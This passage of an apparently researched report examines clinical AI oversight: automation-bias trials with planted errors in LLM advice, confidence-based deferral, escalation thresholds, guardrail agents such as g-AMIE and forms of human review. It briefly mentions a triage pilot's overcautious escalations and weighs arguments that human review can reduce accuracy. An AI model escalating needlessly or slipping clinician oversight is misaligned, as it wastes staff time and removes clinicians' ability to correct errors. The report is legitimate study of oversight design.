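The physicians followed CORA in 127 of these 219 decisions (58%), for a net gain of 93 correct answers. A group that accepted all 48 of CORA's wrong answers and only 79 of its 171 right ones would also have followed it 58% of the time, but with a net gain of only 31. Because a single rate of agreement can't distinguish the two groups, Chanda and colleagues report two rates. The physicians took CORA's advice 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

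The 91% agreement rate from Utah's pilot has the same problem.

Underreliance led the dermatology physicians to give 61 wrong answers, while overreliance led to 17. These counts don't measure harm, since one wrong answer may matter far more to a patient than several others.

### Planting errors in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how wrong advice affects diagnosis, run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM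 Clinician describes these errors as clinically significant.

The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physicians given unaltered advice also named the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

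Only half the cases contained a planted error, so the average understates the effect of each error. If the other three cases were unaffected, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case with an error. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

However, the trial cannshow that flawed advice is worse than no advice, because the comparison group had good advice. A physician who noticed an error and ignored it would still have had less help than one in the comparison group. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the lack of good advice rather than automation bias.

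The most dramatic figures come from a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A product that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusually bad, but the radiologists had little reason to expect that after seeing ten correct ratings.

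Doctors also follow bad advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Teaching clinicians to distrust machines in particular may therefore miss much of the problem, because advice from any source can lead them to abandon a correct first impression.

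### Whether reasons help clinicians catch mistakes

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would notice a system's bad reasons if heat maps on chest X-rays showed them why it gave its answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the study were right about 73% of the time when they diagnosed patients with respiratory failure unaided. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

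The researchers had also trained models to be biased, for example by rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points compared with their unaided performance. Clinicians did not recover the lost accuracy even when heat maps showed that the model was relying on features such as low bone density instead of the lungs.

Later imaging studies give mixed results on whether explanations improve average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists did better with explanations than with predictions alone. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when they could also see which areas of the scan had influenced the prediction.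 Neither result shows that explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong.

Written reasons might work better than heat maps, which need interpretation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without an LLM or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They report that the group given step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a single diagnosis.

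Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad, but their own figures only partly support this:

| Format of advice | LLM's own accuracy | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

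The results depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better because they followed correct advice more often and because GPT-4 gave better advice when asked to reason in steps. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They argue that this check discards cases where the advice made the most difference, and a regression that adjusted for correctness did favour the reasoning. Even so, the trial provides little evidence that written steps make errors easier to catch.

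Spitzer and colleagues suggest a better reason to be wary of lists. A list of five possibilities can look complete, so the radiologist stops considering others.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more comforting conclusion about doctors. The researchers showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions alongside predictions from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. The research group included Ghassemi, who had earlier argued for validation over explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

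Wrong AI predictions could not lower the physicians' accuracy much, because their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time before they saw the AI. The 623 laypeople in the same study, who had to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole, were right 69.7% of the time before they saw the AI. A wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one from an LLM. Some of the difference between the groups may be due to the tasks rather than medical training. Better evidence for the value of expertise is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

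On balance, the evidence on written reasons therefore agrees with Jabbour and colleagues. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's chain of thought also did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, though the estimates are extremely imprecise.

Unlike free-text reasons, citations give clinicians a source to read, but this does not always protect them from wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, whether or not they thought the answer was correct. These judgments were a useful signal, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the rest. But the signal sometimes failed badly. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no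 support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported CORA.

The numbers are small, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to supportive or unsupportive sources. A physician already unsure of an answer may be more likely to see support for another. But these physicians read the evidence before deciding, as defenders of checkable justifications recommend, and still gave up a correct answer in 15 of those 23 cases.

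### When the AI scores higher alone

If clinicians reject good advice and accept bad advice, an AI could do better without them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a well-known example. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to an LLM and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. The LLM alone scored 16 points above the conventional group.

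Two later trials, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found more benefit from combining physicians with AI, but in neither did the combination clearly outperform the AI alone. In a 2025 trial of patient management by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that physicians made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

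One explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had seen CORA's answers were right less often than CORA alone. CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and the physicians were right in 608. The physicians reached the correct answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. If those two rates held elsewhere, physicians would improve on an AI's answers only where the AI was right less than about 76% of the time.

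The second premise of the argument for fuller delegation is that routine human review adds too little to justify its cost. On questions like these, review made the answers less accurate, because doctors changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. A hospital therefore cannot assume that having a doctor review an agent's advice makes the agent safer.

The AI's advantage does not by itself mean that the hospital should remove the doctor, partly because that advantage depends on the questions. CORA was tested on public question sets, which may have been in its underlying model's training data. Using a model from the same family, CORA correctly answered only 62% of questions drawn from recent case reports, although these required free-text answers, which are harder to get right.

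The trials also exclude most of what a clinician contributes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations. A triage nurse can see that a man is grey and sweating, but a written case would either give that information to both the nurse and the agent or leave it out.

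Average scores also count every answer equally. If the 31 answers that physicians corrected included a missed melanoma, and most of the 67 they made wrong concerned the name of a mild rash, their involvement would have been worthwhile. The physicians in these trials were also answering the questions themselves. A reviewer told to overrule an agent only for a specific, stated reason might change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but might also correct fewer wrong answers.

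### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians can overrule an agent only if they could have made the decision without it. Medical Economics warns that physicians who rely on AI for a task may become worse at it, and says researchers have documented this among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

An observational comparison of endoscopists' unassisted work before and after AI arrives cannot separate lost skill from changes in their patients or in how many procedures they do each day. Doctors may also choose to use AI for some patients and not others, which would change the mix of patients examined without it. Even a real decline in performance could mean that doctors still know what to look for but have grown used to prompts and pay less attention when the AI is off. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months of work with or without AI, then tested all of them unaided, could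 distinguish these explanations much better.

Clinicians need their own skills when the AI is unavailable or wrong, so losing those skills weakens their oversight of it. Spitzer and colleagues tested their radiologists at one point in time, and the radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of experience, most of it presumably gained before LLMs existed. Nurses who spend years confirming an agent's triage levels may catch fewer errors than such trials suggest, and new nurses may never develop the habit of choosing a level themselves.

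### Changing how the advice arrives

A simple precaution is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Xu and colleagues compared this with showing the AI's suggestion first. Among physicians who read LLM explanations, the share they classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. Zewe's MIT article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests requiring users to commit to a hypothesis before an AI offers alternatives.

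The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each group had only about 19 physicians, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The researchers also classed physicians as deferential if they got a diagnosis right only when the AI did, but each physician saw only two or three images that the AI had got wrong. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would misdiagnose all of those images 70–80% of the time, and so would usually be classed as deferential. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

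Good advice may also help less when clinicians have already committed to an answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. The dermatology physicians who used CORA had all answered first, and they rejected 61 of the 171 right answers that would have corrected them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, the AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

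Even if recording a first judgement doesn't affect the clinician, it lets a hospital distinguish a nurse who independently agreed with the agent from one who gave way. The hospital can't tell this from the nurse's final triage level alone. It can also check later whether the nurse's first judgement or the agent's was right, and fill in a table like the one for CORA. In triage, the nurse would have to record this judgement within the few minutes available for each patient.

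Another approach is to warn clinicians about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a percentage and a red, amber or green light. The light reflected the average of accuracy ratings by three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

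The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so either could have produced the gain. A person also planted the errors, and other LLMs may spot these more easily than errors a model makes on its own. Models tend to share the mistakes they make on their own, as the six in Srirag and colleagues' triage conversations did. A traffic light that relied on such models could show green for a patient whose urgency all of them had underestimated, giving the nurse another reason to accept the error.

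## Setting the threshold for escalation and handing cases back

A triage agent that acts on its own needs a cut-off, which is the probability of an emergency above which it escalates the patient. Where to set it depends on how bad it is to miss an emergency compared with escalating a patient unnecessarily, and accuracy tests don't measure that.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose an agent estimates that a patient has a probability *p* of being an emergency. If it leaves the patient to wait, it undertriages them with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C_under, where C_under is the cost of undertriage. If it escalates, it overtriages them with probability 1 − *p*, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_over. Escalation is the better choice when

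*p* × C_under > (1 − *p*) × C_over

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

The threshold depends only on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false escalation. If a department considers it 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. For a department that considers it 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A patient with a 3% risk waits in the first department and goes to the front of the queue in the second, even though the same agent gives both departments the same risk estimate.

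The model with an AUC of 0.874 described earlier could miss 3, 11 or 25 of 50 emergencies among 1,000 patients, depending on its threshold. If a false alarm costs one unit, the total costs are:

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 20 to 1 | Cost at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 450 | 465 | 510 | 600 |
| Middle | 11 | 190 | 245 | 410 | 740 |
| High | 25 | 50 | 175 | 550 | 1,300 |

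The high threshold is best if a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the middle one if it is 20 times as bad, and the low one if it is 50 times as bad. The high threshold has the highest accuracy, 92.5%, but only because misses and false alarms count equally towards accuracy.

Research can help a department decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, for instance by measuring how much an hour's delay harms a patient with sepsis or how much of a nurse's time a false escalation takes. But it takes a value judgement to say how many people's extra hour in a waiting room would outweigh one person's permanent disability. A department makes that judgement when it sets a threshold, even if it never discusses it. Escalating at a 10% probability of serious illness, for example, treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

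A single ratio also averages over very different emergencies. Missing a ruptured ectopic pregnancy is much worse than missing a broken wrist, so a department might reasonably set a lower threshold for escalating complaints that could have a fatal cause.

### When escalating one patient delays another

The formula treats each patient separately, which is reasonable when beds and staff are free. In a full department, an escalated patient pushes someone else back, and this happens whether or not the emergency is real. If D is the cost of that delay to other patients, the threshold becomes

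(C_over + D) / (C_over + C_under)

At 50 to 1, a delay that does as much harm as four false escalations raises the threshold from about 2% to 9.8%.

A cautious threshold can mean fewer emergencies get prompt care if it escalates more patients than staff can see. The low threshold in the table escalates 497 patients, including 47 of the 50 emergencies. If staff can see only 230 patients urgently and take them in order of arrival, about 22 of those emergencies will get prompt care. The middle threshold escalates 229 patients, including 39 emergencies, and staff can see all of them urgently.

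Seeing escalated patients in order of risk would avoid most of this loss. The 230 patients with the highest estimated risk would get the 230 places, and the effective threshold would be the risk of the last patient to get one. The agent would then compare patients with one another, and its threshold would change from hour to hour.

Physicians interviewed for *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* also considered capacity, including staff, respirators and intensive care beds. Some named maximising utility as a goal of triage, while others emphasised prioritising the patients who most urgently need care.

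### Two patients and one surgical team

Those goals can conflict. Suppose two patients reach a hospital that has one free surgical team. The first will almost certainly die without an immediate operation and has a 20% chance of surviving with one. The second has a 50% chance of surviving without an immediate operation and a 95% chance with one.

If the surgeons prioritize need, they operate on the first patient, who is in greater danger. This is Larrey's principle, and the ESI mostly follows it. If they prioritize expected benefit, they operate on the second, because surgery raises that patient's chance of survival by 45 percentage points and the first's by only 20. On one strict reading, equal treatment means tossing a coin to give both patients the same chance of surgery.

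Operating on the second patient saves 0.95 lives on average, compared with 0.70 for operating on the first and about 0.83 for the coin toss. This strongly supports choosing by expected benefit, but that principle can put the sickest patients last every time. If "benefit" includes quality of life after treatment, the principle can also disadvantage people with disabilities. The coin toss avoids both problems by ignoring everything the doctors know about the patients' chances.

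The threshold formula already favours expected benefit, because it minimises total harm across patients. It also treats patients equally to some extent if C_under is the same for everyone with the same condition. A developer who lowered C_under for older patients would be making another ethical choice, one that would be easy to overlook in the code.

These principles conflict less often in an ordinary emergency department than in a mass-casualty event, because the department's staff eventually reach almost everyone and the most urgent patients often gain most from fast treatment. Military triage, for example, has an "expectant" category for people unlikely to survive with the care available, which puts benefit ahead of need.

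### Matching an algorithm to a medic

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to find out whether medics would delegate such choices. Its In the Moment programme aims to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers when there is no agreed right answer (DARPA, 2022). Ordinary accuracy tests don't work in these cases because they need an agreed answer to score against.

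*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompts could change the values an LLM applies. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the options as high or low on one of six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion or moral desert (favouring patients with more moral merit). In one scenario, a medic has loaded a wounded man into an ambulance with room for one patient. The medic then learns that the man is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. Keeping the robber in the ambulance counts as high on "continuing care", and swapping him for the clerk counts as low.

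The researchers defined the desired attribute in the prompt. They ran the model five times with that prompt and five times with the opposite prompt, counting each answer to the opposite prompt as a vote against that option. With this method, Meta's Llama 2 model chose the intended option 83% of the time for high values of the attributes and 86% for low values, compared with about 50% without instructions.

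Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may be easier to steer. But the scores measure agreement with the researchers' labels, some of which are debatable. In another scenario, a medic can give three patients a high chance of survival and leave three with a low chance, or give all six a moderate chance. The researchers label the first option risk-averse, but a medic who dreads leaving anyone with a low chance might disagree.

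Measuring alignment with a real person takes more work. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, gave medics a series of triage dilemmas and turned each person's answers into a probability distribution. It showed how strongly the person tended to favour, say, saving the most lives, and how much this varied from case to case. They did the same for the algorithms, then compared the two distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence:

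JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80% of two-option dilemmas, the divergence between the medic and an algorithm that does so in 50% of them is 0.07. It rises to 0.40 for an algorithm that does so in 10%.

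The researchers then showed participants decisions from unnamed decision-makers, without revealing that some were algorithms, and asked whether they would trust these decision-makers and delegate to them. In the first experiment, which had 32 participants (medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics), alignment did not significantly predict trust. Cohn and colleagues say this was partly because they used only about 12 dilemmas per attribute, when their preliminary work had suggested that 30 to 50 were needed.

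In the next study, the researchers added estimates of injury severity. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for the one about patients' later quality of life. When the researchers rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. They developed that method after seeing the weaker result, so the second finding needs to be confirmed with new participants.

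The programme's evaluation team later reported results from 64 military medical personnel in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues). The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 to 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between an algorithm matched to them and an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the programme's developers, gives 85% as the target for the second phase, up from 60%. But a forced choice between two algorithms doesn't show that a medic would willingly delegate to either.

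Britain has run a similar trial. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence science laboratory, Dstl, describes tests at two sites in October 2025 but gives no results. Participants learned only after the exercise that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. This separates the effect of shared values from that of attitudes to machines, but a medic in the field would presumably know they were dealing with an AI and might decide differently.

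People may also want different things from an adviser and a delegate. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study outside medicine, when reading advice, participants chose advisers who shared their reasons more often than advisers who shared their decisions. That preference disappeared when they considered the same advisers for more autonomous roles.

### Why a match is not enough

A medic can trust an algorithm because it shares the medic's faults. One attribute in the programme is "affiliation focus", the tendency to put patients from one's own unit first. An algorithm matched to a medic with a strong affiliation focus would treat a comrade before an equally injured stranger, and the medic might trust it more for that. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment. The algorithm could therefore score well on both alignment and trust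 while treating patients in an unlawful order.

Cohn and colleagues warn that matching an algorithm to someone who puts great weight on quality of life could give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They want standard military doctrine to limit any personalisation.

One argument for the programme is that someone's values will settle these cases whether or not anyone measures them, and measuring them lets a medic see which values an algorithm applies before relying on it. That is a good reason to measure medics' preferences but a weaker reason to copy them. If a hospital matched an agent to each nurse, a patient's place in the queue would depend on who was on shift. The hospital could instead choose its cost ratio and ordering principle openly and apply them to everyone, though a bad choice would then affect every patient.

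### When to hand the case back

Besides escalating the patient or leaving them to wait, the agent can defer by handing the case to a person. It should defer when the expected loss from deciding on its own exceeds the cost of human review plus the loss expected after the review. The expected loss from deciding on its own is the smaller of *p* × C_under and (1 − *p*) × C_over, since the agent would pick the better option.

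Take a ratio of 20 to 1, with a false escalation costing one unit. Suppose a review takes staff time worth 0.3 units, and reviewers' own mistakes cost an average of 0.2. The agent should then defer whenever its expected loss is above 0.5:

| Probability of an emergency | Agent's action |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Leaves the patient to wait |
| 2.5% to 50% | Defers to a person |
| Above 50% | Escalates |

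If the department gets busy and a review adds a loss of 0.6, the range for deferral narrows to between 4% and 20%. If a review adds more than about 0.75, the agent should never defer, because its expected loss from deciding alone is at most 0.95. Utah's overcautious escalations, nine in every 100 requests, show that deferring too readily also has a downside.

The loss after review depends on the reviewer. The dermatology physicians who saw CORA's answers changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, so deferring to reviewers like them would add to the harm. An unsure agent should hand over a case only if the person receiving it is likely to do better.

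The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities. Suppose an agent estimates a 2% risk of an emergency for each of 1,000 patients, but 6% of them are emergencies. The agent leaves them all to wait and misses 60 emergencies instead of the 20 it expected. It would have deferred all of them to a person if it had estimated the risk correctly.

### Estimating an agent's confidence

When an LLM writes "probable appendicitis", it does not give a calibrated probability, so researchers have to estimate one or find a substitute. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) compares several substitutes. The paper's agent, which can run entirely on a hospital's own computers, questions a simulated patient, requests examination and test results, and submits one diagnosis. The main test used 551 emergency cases from a Boston hospital, covering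 seven conditions such as appendicitis and pneumonia.

One measure was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to each word, or part of a word, as it wrote the diagnosis. If a diagnosis has two parts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. This score reflects how readily those words follow from the preceding text, so a wrong diagnosis can still score highly.

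The researchers also measured consistency by running the agent five times on each case and using a separate language model to score how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. Consistency distinguished right from wrong diagnoses better than word probabilities did, with an AUC of 0.860 compared with 0.747.

The difference was clearer when the researchers withheld the history from the simulated patient, which then made up its answers. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2% and its consistency also fell sharply, but word probabilities changed much less. For pneumonia, word probabilities rose while accuracy fell.

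Zhang and colleagues then simulated a policy in which the agent handled only cases with a consistency score of at least 0.90:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Agent defers | 230 | 49 | 279 |

The agent kept 49.4% of cases and was right in 98.9% of those. Physicians would have had to review the other 279 cases to find 49 errors. The 98.9% figure is based on only three errors, so the agent's true error rate in the cases it kept could plausibly be as high as 3%.

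Some apparent errors were problems with the labels. In one case, the agent consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, which matched the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for this condition, so the recorded diagnosis was diverticulitis.

Other errors were real, and rerunning the agent could not expose them. In a separate set of difficult published cases, the agent repeatedly settled on a familiar diagnosis and gave too little weight to the evidence against it. For example, it diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland.

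A consistency score of 0.90 does not mean the agent has a 90% chance of being right, and the score's meaning changes with the set-up. At a cut-off of 0.85, replacing the language model that compared the diagnoses raised the share of cases the agent kept from 62.6% to 73.9%, without making its diagnoses in those cases more accurate. On the published cases, the agent kept 32% at the same cut-off and got about one in ten of those wrong. A hospital therefore has to set its own cut-off using its own patients' cases, and check it again whenever the software changes.

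It should also check different groups of patients separately. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in older patients, and their exploratory results suggested that this may also be true among the cases the agent keeps. A cut-off that looks safe on average could allow more errors in the patients most likely to be harmed by them.

Five runs use about five times as much computing as one, and the deferral rule should account for that. The tests also covered diagnosis, but a hospital could use the same method for urgency. When Sentinel's developers ran it five times on 100 readings, its urgency levels varied for 17 of them, and those readings would be obvious candidates for deferral.

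CoDoC (Google DeepMind, 2023) uses a different method to decide when to rely on an AI and when to defer to a clinician. It works with AI systems that read medical images and give each image a score for the likelihood of disease. CoDoC compares the AI's scores and clinicians' opinions with the true results in past cases to learn at which scores clinicians were more accurate than the AI. It then defers new cases with those scores to a clinician.

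CoDoC is closer to the deferral rule than a consistency cut-off is, because it compares the AI's likely errors with the reviewer's. On data from a UK breast screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual system, in which two specialists read each scan and a further review settles disagreements. It did so without missing more cancers, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

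Those results came from past scans, and building such a system for a triage agent would be harder. CoDoC's training data must include the true result for each case. In breast screening, biopsies and later scans can provide it, but in triage there is only a nurse's judgement or the care that followed. Developers would have to choose one of these as the standard, and the system would learn when nurses are more accurate than the agent by that standard.

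## Forms of human oversight and what each can catch

An agent that hands over the cases it is unsure about can still be wrong in the cases it keeps, as happened three times in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. To find these mistakes, someone has to check cases the agent hasn't handed over.

People can do this at five points:

| Form of oversight | Who checks, and what they see | When they check | What they can stop |
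|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | A clinician who watches the conversation | Within seconds or minutes | The conversation |
| Approval before action | A clinician who reads the recommendation and the information behind it | At any time before the patient needs a decision | The decision |
| Review after action | A clinician who reads the same material later | Hours or weeks after the decision | The rest of the treatment |
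| Sampled audit | An auditor who reads a fraction of the cases | Usually every month or quarter | An error that keeps recurring |
| Outcome monitoring | A hospital, company or regulator that tracks harm, complaints and later care | Over months | The whole service |

The forms of oversight further down the table generally cost less but are slower to catch problems. Utah's prescription pilot is due to move from approval to review after action, and then to a sampled audit.

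### Approving the agent's work before the patient sees it

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Google tested approval before action with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of its conversational medical system, AMIE. g-AMIE takes a patient's history but may not diagnose the patient or make recommendations about their tests, treatment or habits. Only a physician can authorise such advice.

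g-AMIE consists of three agents that run on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A dialogue agent interviews the patient by text, drafts a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions that would help tell them apart, and gives the patient a summary to correct. A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and tries up to three times to rewrite any that contain individual advice. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities. After the interview, a third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

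The physician reviews all this on a screen that the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Because the interview is already over, the physician can do this at any convenient time.

The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with someone from a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Both human groups had to follow g-AMIE's rule against individual advice and write the same kind of note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had done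 the interview, and 19 others judged the quality.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (scored by an AI) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

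g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, 64.2% compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. Reviewing its work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the human groups' notes. Such errors can affect the diagnosis, as when g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

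Yet the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in only about four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved the physicians' lists in 12 cases and the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' in ten. Part of the difference may be regression to the mean, since g-AMIE's lists started out better and had more room to get worse. Reviewers also made many edits to shorten g-AMIE's long notes, which would not improve a diagnosis. Some edits removed g-AMIE's reasons for the diagnosis, which would make the decision harder for the next clinician to check.

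Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the study as a contest between AI and clinicians. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and normally discuss it with the patient, but in the study they had to question patients by text without discussing a diagnosis, and they had no training in doing so. The researchers say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The reviewers were also untrained in their task, and some wanted to contact the patient directly, which the interface did not allow. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The study supports only the claim that an agent can hold back advice and prepare a case well enough for a physician to decide, not that g-AMIE with a reviewer is better than a doctor working normally.

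### The arithmetic of approval

A reviewer can catch most of an agent's errors and still barely reduce the number of wrong decisions, because the reviewer can also overturn correct ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 40 wrong. If the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but changes 2% of the correct decisions to wrong ones, about 35 decisions end up wrong.

| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
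|---|---|---|
| Reviewer leaves the decision alone | 941 right | 16 wrong |
| Reviewer changes the decision | 19 wrong | 24 right |

After the review, 35 decisions are wrong instead of 40, so the error rate has fallen from 4% to about 3.5%. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils, the final error rate is

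*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces the number of errors only if *w* is less than *ec* / (1 − *e*), which is 2.5% here. A reviewer who changed 3% of the correct decisions to wrong ones would leave about 45 errors, five more than the agent made alone.

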